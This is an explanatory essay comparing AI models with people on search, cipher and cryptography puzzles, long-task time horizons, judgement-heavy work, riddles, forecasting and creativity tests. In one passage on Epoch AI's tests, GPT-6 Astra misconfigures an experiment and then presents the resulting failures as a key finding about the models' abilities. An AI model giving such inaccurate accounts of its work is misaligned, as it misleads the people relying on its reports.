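A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 92% in 50 and 99% in 100. A person who is right half the time but has the patience for only one attempt would be less likely to succeed than the model with 50.

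Independence is a strong assumption. A model may average 5% on a set of problems because it always solves the same one in twenty and never solves the others. Its score then stays at 5% however often it tries. Real models fall between this case and full independence, so extra attempts usually help less than the formula suggests.

Even when the formula holds, someone still has to identify a correct attempt. Fifty attempts at p = 0.05 produce an average of 2.5 correct answers. Choosing one attempt at random gives a 5% chance of being right, the same as trying once. A perfect verifier raises this to 92%, the chance that at least one attempt is correct.

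An imperfect verifier gives something in between. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones, and the model keeps trying until an answer passes. The probability that the accepted answer is correct is

p / (p + f(1 − p))

If 5% of attempts are correct and the check accepts every correct answer but also 1% of wrong ones, 84% of accepted answers are correct. If it accepts 10% of wrong ones, that share falls to 34%. More attempts do not raise the share, because they produce more wrong answers that pass as well as more right ones. When correct answers are rarer, the check has to be stricter to keep the share the same.

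Majority voting needs no verifier, but it works only if the correct answer is the model's most common one. On a yes-or-no question, taking the majority of 25 independent votes raises accuracy from 60% to 85% for a model that is usually right, but lowers it from 40% to 15% for one that is usually wrong. On a question with many possible answers, a correct answer that appears 5% of the time can win if the errors are scattered, but it will almost certainly lose to a single wrong answer that appears 30% of the time. A verifier could still pick out the correct answer.

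Attempts can also be spread over many problems. OpenAI's October 2026 run on open problems had a 6% success rate and produced more than 200 solutions. That rate is low for a mathematician who needs one particular answer, but the run is useful to anyone who would value a solution to any of the problems.

### A search with an exact check

The same month, a model solved an old puzzle in cryptography for which an exact check exists. Much of the internet relies on digital signatures that use elliptic curves, here equations of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, with arithmetic modulo a large prime. The US standards agency NIST published a set of these curves in 2000. Each curve's value of b came from a 160-bit number, called a seed, that had been scrambled by a hash function. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds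 without explanation. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds until it found a curve it could break.

The best clue to the origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA. According to *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026), he recalled in 2014 that the seeds came from hashing a humorous English message, which he had since forgotten. Searches for the message failed, and in 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for finding it. An Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the message, and Claude solved it in under 30 minutes, as *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports.

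Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, describes how Claude went about it:

1. It guessed that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and wrote a program to test whether pieces of each seed looked like consecutive outputs of one.
2. It noticed that in some seeds, every 32-bit block began with a zero. This would happen by chance once in 5,810 cases, and it fitted a common generator called lrand48.
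3. The seeds of the most widely used curves preserved fewer bits of each output. For those, Claude used lattice reduction, a standard mathematical method that can recover a generator's hidden state from partial outputs.
4. It ran the generator backwards to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock.

Anyone can check this answer by running the generator forwards. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own program to do so, started it from a clock time on August 16, 1997, and found that the 1,842nd number it produced was the published seed of the P-256 curve. Two years of possible start times, with 7,000 candidates from each, give fewer than a trillion of the roughly 10⁴⁸ possible 160-bit seeds. A wrong theory of this kind would therefore match a given seed by luck about once in 10³⁶ tries.

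About half of the usable seeds in these runs never appeared in a standard, and Valsorda found no good reason why the program had skipped them. Even so, the NSA would have had far too few choices of clock time and candidate to aim for a rare kind of weak curve.

Cook describes the work as largely brute force, with some cleverness in deciding what to try. That cleverness mattered a great deal, because people who hashed jokes were searching where there was no answer, so p was zero and more attempts could not have helped. Claude contributed mainly by looking in a different place. This is not a clean comparison between a model and people, however, because the people were following a false clue that the prompt left out. Solinas's story was also public, so Claude may have encountered it in training and disregarded it.

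### A search with a looser check

Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and one image of a letter written in cipher to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809. Astra deciphered it in six hours, according to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*. There was no published solution to check against, so the evidence that Astra's solution is right is that it reads as sensible text and fits the known history. Church argues that a wrong key would have essentially no chance of producing such a result.

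The strength of that argument depends on the length of the message. If a cipher replaces each letter with another, there are 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. Ordinary English is predictable enough that each letter of the message rules out, on average, roughly nine-tenths of the remaining keys. After about 28 letters, only one key should still give readable text. With a much shorter message, several keys could each give a different sensible sentence, and a model that keeps trying keys might stop at the wrong one. The Napoleonic letter mixed symbols, numbers and letters, so its key was more complicated and took more text to determine, but the letter ran to two dozen lines.

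Church also asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. Tomokiyo later said that AI had solved most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). The rest may stay unsolved for years, because there is less material to help a model solve them.

Astra's advantage in deciphering the letter was mostly speed and patience. It took six hours, while the job could have taken weeks without digital tools, according to The Straits Times. "What AI mostly brings is persistence," Church told the news agency AFP. The letter was in an online archive, but nobody had thought it worth the work, and Church points out that historians usually have more important things to do than decipher such messages. The result therefore doesn't show that Astra beat two centuries of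 codebreakers.

### How models search

Besides making repeated attempts, a reasoning model can search within a single attempt by considering one possibility after another before it answers. Earlier models were bad at this in ordinary prose. On 11 types of puzzle that require trying several paths and backing out of dead ends, GPT-4 solved 1.4% of the problems when it reasoned in words, and o1-preview solved 18.6%. GPT-4's success rate rose above 57% when it instead wrote a program for A*, a standard algorithm that keeps track of partial routes and extends the most promising one, and had several tries at it. The program kept track of the search, which the model could not do reliably in text. GPT-6 Astra used the same approach when it wrote its own maze solver for ARC-AGI-3.

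Some problems have a shortcut that makes a long search unnecessary. For *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected 478 difficult brainteasers from a puzzle website. Many have both a short solution that depends on an insight and a longer one that involves trying cases. OpenAI's o3 solved 79.6% of the mathematical puzzles and 68.4% of the logical ones. Models often found the insight, but sometimes tried cases even when a shorter solution existed. Han and colleagues suggest that training may be the reason, since it can reward a correct final answer however the model reached it.

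The researchers also used a prompt that told models to reason rigorously and avoid guesswork, shortcuts and brute force. The prompt did not change o3's score on the mathematical puzzles and raised its score on the logical ones to 71.2%. If o3 had relied on brute force for most of its correct answers, the prompt should have lowered its scores, but o3 may have ignored the instruction. The study had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people use brute force less than models do.

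Board games let researchers examine a search move by move. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against one another on a 4-by-9 board. For the 14 models whose full written reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to convert the text into trees showing the moves a model considered, the replies it expected, and so on.

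The models looked between 1.00 and 3.48 moves ahead on average, counting both players' moves. Earlier research on human players of the same game estimated 4 to 6, with better players looking further. Among the models, those that considered more possible first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

The models also made little use of the distant moves that they did write about. Chen and colleagues predicted each model's choices in two ways. One method worked back from the ends of the lines of play that the model had considered, as a careful player would, and the other judged only the position after the first move. The second method predicted every model's choices better. On turns where only one method was right, it was the second 1,236 times and the first 512 times.

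To test whether the models depended on longer lines of play in ways these calculations missed, the researchers deleted parts of three models' written reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move, along with the final statement of the decision, changed the choice on 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences cut this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis as well made almost no further difference.

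People seem to play this game well by looking further ahead, while the models relied on comparing more first moves. The two depth figures are not strictly comparable, because researchers read the models' search from text but inferred people's search from their moves. A model may also look ahead without writing it down. It is also unclear how far the finding applies to today's leading models, because their developers release only summaries of the reasoning and outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis.

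## Which reasoning tasks do people still do better, and why?

METR, the organization behind RE-Bench, has since tested models on much longer tasks and on work that a program can't score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks, where a program can check the result. Models still did badly on some tasks that require judgement, although they are also improving on work that is hard to score.

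### How long a task can a model complete?

METR measures progress with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It then fits a curve to a model's results, which can be written as

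P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. For an 80% chance of success, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, so if β is 1, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as its time horizon. Neither t nor h measures how long the model itself works, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

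In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year. In January METR (2026) had estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. METR warned in May that its older tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a harder set was needed.

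METR's task lengths leave out the people who failed, so a 27-hour horizon does not mean that models succeed half as often as people at such tasks. If most people give up on a task and one finishes it in ten hours, METR counts it as a ten-hour task, though it is harder than that for a typical professional. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than the horizon lengths.

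Other features of the tasks also make the models look better. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a success test that a program can run. METR says the people it pays are like new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project when they start. An employee who already knows the code would finish the equivalent job sooner. Most jobs also involve other people, but none of METR's tasks required going back and forth with a person, as METR (2026) pointed out in another note that January.

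Company data suggest that these differences matter a great deal. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their staff use AI for research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these figures with time horizons extrapolated from the same models' benchmark scores. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which is not METR's own measurement, and part may arise because employees know their projects well and so need less time. But both errors would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33, so models probably do have much shorter horizons on everyday research than on METR's tasks.

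### Tasks that require judgement

METR also gave models two tasks that had no automatic check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

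The first result shows that models fell short of a professional standard, but not how far they trail people, since a researcher's own first proposal may not be useful either. The second compares models with people, but any score for judging philosophy depends on whose judgement counts as right. The exact size of either gap therefore deserves little weight.

Training plausibly explains both. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs an automatic check, and developers have none for choices of research direction. It may take months or years to find out whether a choice was good.

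Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on a broader range of its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

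In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), staff marked the models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. That score is still a failure, because a manager would reject the work or send it back. It also does not mean that the model has done 65% of the work, since the requirements it missed may be the hard ones.

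While running a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the limit on the length of their output too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A program can carry out every step of that experiment correctly, but somebody has to notice that a surprising result is more likely to be a fault in the set-up than a real finding, which Astra failed to do. In another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to work from but still produced a chart crammed with too much information, while an Epoch designer drew a clean and simple one.

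In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check its own draft would not have fixed the problem.

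This comparison measures models against the standard that employees are expected to meet, not against the scores of a group who did every task under the same conditions. The result changes with a lower standard, since two of the Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would have. Epoch also dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that drops the tasks models can do will always show people ahead on the rest. Even so, the best score rose from 65% to 82% in under a month, which suggests that people's lead may not last long if the two rounds are comparable.

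### Exact rules that are hard to find or follow

People also lead on some tasks where a program can check the answer. One is A2RBench, a set of abstract puzzles published in May 2026. Fifteen people with no time limit solved 68.5% of a representative sample, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved 39.8%.

*A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles written by language models. Each puzzle shows a few inputs and outputs, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. The inputs may be sequences, flat grids or three-dimensional blocks. One rule rearranges a list of n items by moving the item at position i to position i × k, where k is the smallest whole number above 1 that shares no factor with n other than 1. The count starts again from 0 whenever it reaches n. With 14 items, k is 3, so the item at position 2 moves to position 6, and the item at position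 5 moves to position 1 (15 minus 14).

To catch faulty puzzles, the researchers required a model to write each rule as a program f, and a second program g that undoes it. A puzzle passed only if g(f(x)) = x for every input x. This check catches many programming errors. Ma and colleagues say that it also guarantees a unique solution. That is true only in the sense that the rule gives one output for each input, because more than one rule may still fit the examples. If every example had 14 items, a solver could reasonably conclude that the rule is "multiply the position by 3". On a list of 11 items, that gives a valid rearrangement, but the official answer would come from multiplying by 2.

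The paper acknowledges that several rules can fit the same examples, and treats the simplest as the right one. People and models may differ on what is simple, so some of the 29-point gap could come from people sharing the puzzle-makers' expectations. However, the puzzle-makers were mostly language models, which should have favoured the models. Fifteen people are also too few to tell us much about people in general.

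Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, and people can lose this kind of lead within a year. On ARC-AGI-3, which also requires players to work out unstated rules, the best score rose from below 1% to nearly 100% within six months. The A2RBench result is good evidence that people led on these puzzles when the researchers ran the test, but they may have lost that lead since.

A more recent example of a human lead is the video game *Slay the Spire*, in which the player builds a deck of cards and uses it to win a long series of fights. The software decides whether the player has won. Epoch AI has models play through the screen without help, clicking as a person would. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty by October 2026, though models had struggled to win at all six months earlier. At the highest difficulty, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol,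 won 20% of its runs and Astra won 17%, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

The length of the game may explain why such a wide gap appears only at the highest difficulty. Suppose a run contains 50 decisions at which a mistake would be fatal, and a player gets each one right with probability q, so the chance of winning is q⁵⁰. A player who makes a mistake at 3.2% of these decisions would win 20% of runs, while one who makes a mistake at 0.3% would win 85%. At an easier setting, where fewer mistakes are fatal or the player can recover from them, both players would win most of their games. A model could therefore close the gap quickly by cutting an error rate that is already low.

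Familiarity with the game explains some, but not all, of the models' success. *Slay the Spire* is nearly ten years old, and people have written a lot about how to play it, so Epoch also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's highest difficulty, which is easier than the original's, while some of the world's best players won about 95%. These results don't suggest that an ordinary player would do better than Astra.

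Chess has exact rules too, and specialized programs have beaten the best people at it since Deep Blue. General language models were far weaker when their chess last drew much attention, in August 2025. Eight of them played a knockout tournament on Google's Kaggle platform, and OpenAI's o3 won. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated o3's rating at about 1200, below that of a typical club player. That was more than a year ago, so we can't infer from it how well GPT-6.2 Astra plays.

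Whether people can beat a language model at chess also depends on the harness. A model that is allowed to write and run programs can write a chess engine and let it choose the moves. Without that help, the model has to keep track of the board and compare lines of play in text. The rules define exactly which moves are legal and who has won, but choosing good moves still requires looking ahead, and models playing four-in-a-row made little use of the distant moves they considered. Because the rules are exact, a developer who thinks it worthwhile can train a model by having it play millions of games, which makes this weakness easier to fix than one in research judgement.

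### Familiar problems with a changed detail

A model may solve a well-known problem by recalling the answer. Researchers test for this by changing a detail so that the remembered answer is wrong. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) did this with 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick.

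Nine models answered every riddle ten times in each version. A hundred people from Princeton University's participant pool each answered six riddles on paper, in a quiet room with no time limit. Models got 84.9% of the real riddles right, compared with 50.5% for people. On the altered riddles, people got 80.5% right and models only 50.7%. An overall score on an equal mix of the two versions would have hidden this difference, because models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%.

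Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles. People's errors on the real riddles were more varied, and 57.6% came from taking the question too literally. Fascendini and colleagues compare the models' mistake to one children make when they learn a new strategy and overuse it before they learn when it is appropriate.

Memorization explains at least part of the models' pattern. When given the first 40% of each riddle, models could reproduce up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Models that had memorized more riddles solved more of the real ones. When a model had memorized a riddle, it was more likely to solve that riddle and less likely to solve the altered version. The comparison on real riddles was also biased against people, because the researchers excluded human answers to riddles the participant already knew but kept model answers to riddles the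 model had memorized.

In June 2026, people did better on the altered riddles than the nine models did on average, but not better than the best model. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% across the real and altered riddles. Since it could not have scored above 100% on the real ones, it must have got about 82% or more of the altered ones right, slightly more than people did. None of the nine models used extended reasoning, and the prompt asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation, which gave them little room to reconsider.

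An earlier dispute concerned the letter analogies on which GPT-3 had outscored university students in 2023. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) shuffled the alphabet and gave people and models the new order along with the problem. For example, if the alphabet begins k, b, x, r, m and kbx changes to kbr, then bxr should change to bxm, because the last letter moves one place along in both cases. Someone who follows the ordinary alphabet will get this wrong.

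People solved analogy problems about as well with shuffled alphabets as with the normal one, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much worse with the shuffled ones. The models could usually name the next letter when researchers tested whether they understood the new alphabets. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill at analogies depended on familiar material.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who had reported the original result, replied that the models had trouble with counting positions in an unfamiliar sequence, not with seeing the analogy. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people. This is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 could not see the analogy, but a weaker defence of the original comparison, because the people had needed no program to follow a shuffled alphabet printed in front of them.

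All the models in that dispute are now old, and reasoning models can do the counting step by step in text. The shuffled alphabets are still useful because they separate knowing the alphabet from applying a relation to it, which a normal analogy problem tests together. The results from the altered riddles show that human performance needs the same scrutiny, since half of people's answers to the real riddles were wrong too.

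### Answers that arrive late

A forecast has a checkable answer, but nobody can check it yet. Forecasting tournaments ask for the probability that something will happen by a stated date, and score each forecast once the date has passed. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

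The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench continually compares language models with people, including superforecasters, who had exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower scores are better). The scores were adjusted for question difficulty because the superforecasters had made their forecasts in the summer of 2024, while newer models had answered later questions. The institute calculated that if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The superforecasters' lead may already be gone.

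Forecasting is a fair test because no model can have memorized the answer to a question about next month, but the results are slow because researchers have to wait for enough questions to resolve. If the gap between two forecasters averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, it takes (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 216 independent questions before the gap exceeds its 95% error margin. By the time that many have resolved, the developer has often released a newer model. GPT-4.5, for example, was eight months old when it led the October 2025 table.

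Training is also slower when answers arrive late. A developer can reward a model for correct proofs thousands of times a day, but has to wait a year to reward a good forecast about next year. Developers can avoid the wait by using past questions whose answers are now known, but only if the model has not already read what happened. The questions have to date from after the model's training text ends, which leaves far fewer of them than mathematics problems, and any search tool has to hide every page written after the forecast date.

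## Do models score higher than people on short creativity tests?

Leading language models do about as well as the average person on short creativity tests, and often better, but the highest scores still come from people. These tests ask for things like unusual uses for a brick. Unlike forecasts, the answers can't be checked against later events, but psychologists have found ways to score how creative they are.

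### How the tests work

In the alternative uses task, test-takers list as many creative uses as they can for an everyday object, usually within a few minutes. Building a house is a typical answer for a brick, and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Scorers may count the ideas (fluency) and the categories they fall into (flexibility), measure how detailed they are (elaboration), and judge how unusual they are (originality).

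The Torrance tests are a longer set of verbal and visual tasks with similar scoring. One verbal task asks for the consequences of an impossible event, such as people no longer needing sleep. Guzik, Byrge and Gilde reported in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored in the top 1% for both fluency and originality on a Torrance test. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* that the study used only one of the tasks and recruited only 24 undergraduates. A program that can write a long list in seconds also has an advantage in fluency.

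The divergent association task (DAT) removes that advantage by asking everyone for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Names and technical terms don't count. Galaxy, velvet and hurricane would make a good start, while cat, dog and hamster would not, according to University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. A program scores the first seven valid words, so a few spelling mistakes do no harm. It represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers based on which words tend to appear together in a large body of text. The similarity of two embeddings v and w is the cosine of the angle between them:

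sim(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The semantic distance between the words is 1 minus this similarity. Seven words form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, and the score is

DAT = 100 × (sum of the 21 distances) / 21

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but made-up ones with two numbers each are enough to show the calculation. Let cat be (4, 3), dog (3, 4) and thimble (4, −3), all of length 5.

- Cat and dog have a similarity of (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 25 = 0.96, so their distance is 0.04.
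- Cat and thimble have a similarity of (4 × 4 − 3 × 3) / 25 = 0.28, so their distance is 0.72.
- Dog and thimble have a similarity of (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / 25 = 0, so their distance is 1.

The average distance is 0.587, so these three words score about 59. In a list of seven words, one pair of closely related words lowers the score much less. If 20 of the 21 pairs have a distance of 0.85 and the other has a distance of 0.2, the score is 82 instead of 85. Most people score between 50 and 100.

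### From an early lead to larger samples

In some early comparisons, models scored much higher than people. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) compared 151 people in the United States, each paid $8, with 151 separate GPT-4 sessions on the alternative uses task, a consequences task and the DAT. On the first two tasks, the researchers told GPT-4 to give the same number of ideas as the person it was paired with, so it could not score higher by writing longer lists. A program scored originality by the semantic distance between the prompt and each answer. The table shows the average scores, with standard deviations in brackets, and the Cohen's d calculated from them.

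| Task | People | GPT-4 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a fork | 0.79 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.02) | 1.6 |
| Uses for a rope | 0.68 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.02) | 2.5 |
| If people needed no sleep | 0.67 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.02) | 1.1 |
| If people walked on their hands | 0.67 (0.06) | 0.73 (0.01) | 1.4 |
| DAT | 76.95 (6.13) | 84.56 (3.05) | 1.6 |

All five gaps are large by Cohen's convention. However, GPT-4's answers were much longer, at about 15 words per use compared with 3 for people, and 39 words per consequence compared with 5. Longer answers can stray further from the prompt, so length may account for part of the lead on the first four rows. Length can't explain the DAT result, because all answers on that test were single words.

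A much larger comparison on the DAT found a smaller lead. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 lists from each model with lists from 100,000 people in five English-speaking countries, balanced by age and sex. GPT-4 beat the human average and Google's GeminiPro matched it. The other models in the main comparison scored below it, including GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, and Anthropic's Claude 3. The study then added models released up to June 2025. Several also beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of people, and they fell even further below the averages of the top quarter and top tenth.

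If scores follow a bell curve, a model can outscore three in four people and still score below the average of the top half of people. That average lies 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average, which is higher than 79% of individual scores. The averages of the top quarter and top tenth are higher than about 90% and 96% of individual scores. GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores, when the researchers set its temperature to the highest value they tried. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words.

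*Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) found that models scored no higher than people on average. It compared answers from about 10,000 people in Asia, North America, Europe and Australia with nearly 200,000 answers from models, and both groups averaged about 79. Human scores ranged from around 35 to 95, while the models' scores stayed between 70 and 85, according to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026). An earlier version of the study, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, reports that telling models to answer as a creative genius such as Leonardo da Vinci or Marie Curie lowered their scores.

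Newer and larger models do not clearly score higher than people. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports DAT scores for 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, based on 700 answers from each. Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank with size. A curve fitted to the results implies averages of about 75 for GPT-5.4, 77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 83 for the Chinese model Kimi 2.6, compared with an average of 80.9 for 26,585 people. A model's actual average can differ from the curve by several points, and the sizes used for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are estimates because the companies do not publish them. Even so, the results show no sign of the steep improvement that models have made in mathematics.

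On a different word test, the leading models also tied with a representative sample of American adults, but they trailed a group of professional actors. *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (Qiu and Hu, 2025) had models start from a given word and write chains of 20 associated words, then measured the distances between the words. It compared the results with chains that Gray and colleagues had collected from people for a study published in 2019, before participants could have used ChatGPT. Human scores ranged from 0.346 to 0.850, and model scores from 0.689 to 0.825.

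Models do much better when a connection between ideas has to be correct as well as unexpected. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025), people's average score across three short tasks was lower than every model's. People produced a factually correct association 22.1% of the time, compared with 59.0% for models, and a valid analogy 32.9% of the time, compared with 53.4%. The models tended to link named people and places through facts such as who wrote what, while the human participants linked everyday objects and feelings. Wide reading helps models make these factual links, as it helped them predict neuroscience results.

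### How a model can win on average and lose at the top

Both the DAT and the association chains gave models a narrower range of scores than people, so a model can lead on average and still trail in the upper tail. Suppose that human scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a model's scores follow one with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With a combined spread of √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.118, the probability that a random model score beats a random human one is

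Φ(0.5 / 1.118) = Φ(0.447) ≈ 67%

The model outscores the human in two out of three pairings, but people are more likely to get very high scores. A score of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean in the human distribution and three in the model's.

| Score | Share of human scores above it | Share of model scores above it |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
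| 2 | 2.3% | 0.13% |

People are more likely than the model to exceed any given score above 1, and about 17 times as likely to score above 2. The model is useful for avoiding a bad answer, but asking many people is a better way to get one brilliant idea.

Repeated attempts could make up for this in principle. The best of 100 people would score about 2.5 on average, and roughly one model answer in 34,000 reaches that level. On the DAT, a program could score every list and pick out the best one. Most creative work can't be scored automatically, so a person would have to read through the thousands of answers. Real models also repeat themselves. In the study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, the word "microscope" appeared in 70% of GPT-4's lists.

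The score above which people overtake a model depends on the size of the model's average lead. In Hubert and colleagues' DAT results, GPT-4's scores were also about half as spread out as people's, but its lead was larger than in the example. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, people have the larger share only above a score of about 92, which fewer than 1% of either group would reach.

### What the meta-analyses found

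*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. It includes 28 publications with 8,214 participants, selected from 691 found in a search of research published up to May 2, 2025. Some of the 28 cover only people working with AI, so the comparison of AI alone with people alone uses 21 publications, with 100 separate comparisons and 4,582 participants.

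The combined effect was g = −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16, so there was no significant difference between AI and people. That average hides enormous disagreement. Holzner and colleagues estimate that the true effect varied from one comparison to another with a standard deviation of about 1.04. If these effects follow a bell curve, AI leads by more than half a standard deviation in about 30% of settings, and people lead by that much in about 33%. Much of the variation depends on the model, the task and the participants:

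| Comparisons involving | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.13 to 0.87 |
| Alternative uses task | 0.86 | 0.36 to 1.35 |
| Consequences task | 1.22 | 0.02 to 2.42 |
| Creative writing | −0.72 | −1.01 to −0.42 |
| Laypeople | 0.92 | 0.20 to 1.63 |
| Business participants | 0.54 | −0.58 to 1.66 |
| Academic participants | −0.22 | −0.45 to 0.00 |

AI did well on short tests and badly on creative writing, so the overall figure of −0.05 (positive numbers favour AI) depends heavily on how many comparisons of each kind researchers happened to publish. Across the whole meta-analysis, 38% of the effect sizes came from creative writing and only 10% from the alternative uses task. If those proportions had been reversed, the overall figure would probably have favoured AI.

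The 100 comparisons are also less independent than they look, because 52 of them come from a single publication with 467 university participants. Holzner and colleagues found that leaving out any one comparison barely changed their result, but this doesn't show what would happen if all 52 were left out.

The meta-analysis also checked whether some results had gone unpublished. Small studies should miss the true effect in both directions about equally often, so a lopsided pattern suggests that some are missing. This one was lopsided, and a standard correction that fills in 24 hypothetical missing results changed the estimate to g = 0.36 in favour of AI, with an interval from 0.13 to 0.60. The corrected estimate should not replace the original, since studies of different tasks can produce a lopsided pattern even when none are missing. But it means the meta-analysis can't rule out a modest lead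 for AI.

The biggest weakness of the meta-analysis by Holzner and colleagues today is the age of the models. About half of the effect sizes came from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and many of the rest came from weak early chatbots such as Alpaca and Dolly. Holzner and colleagues expected that reasoning models might shift the average.

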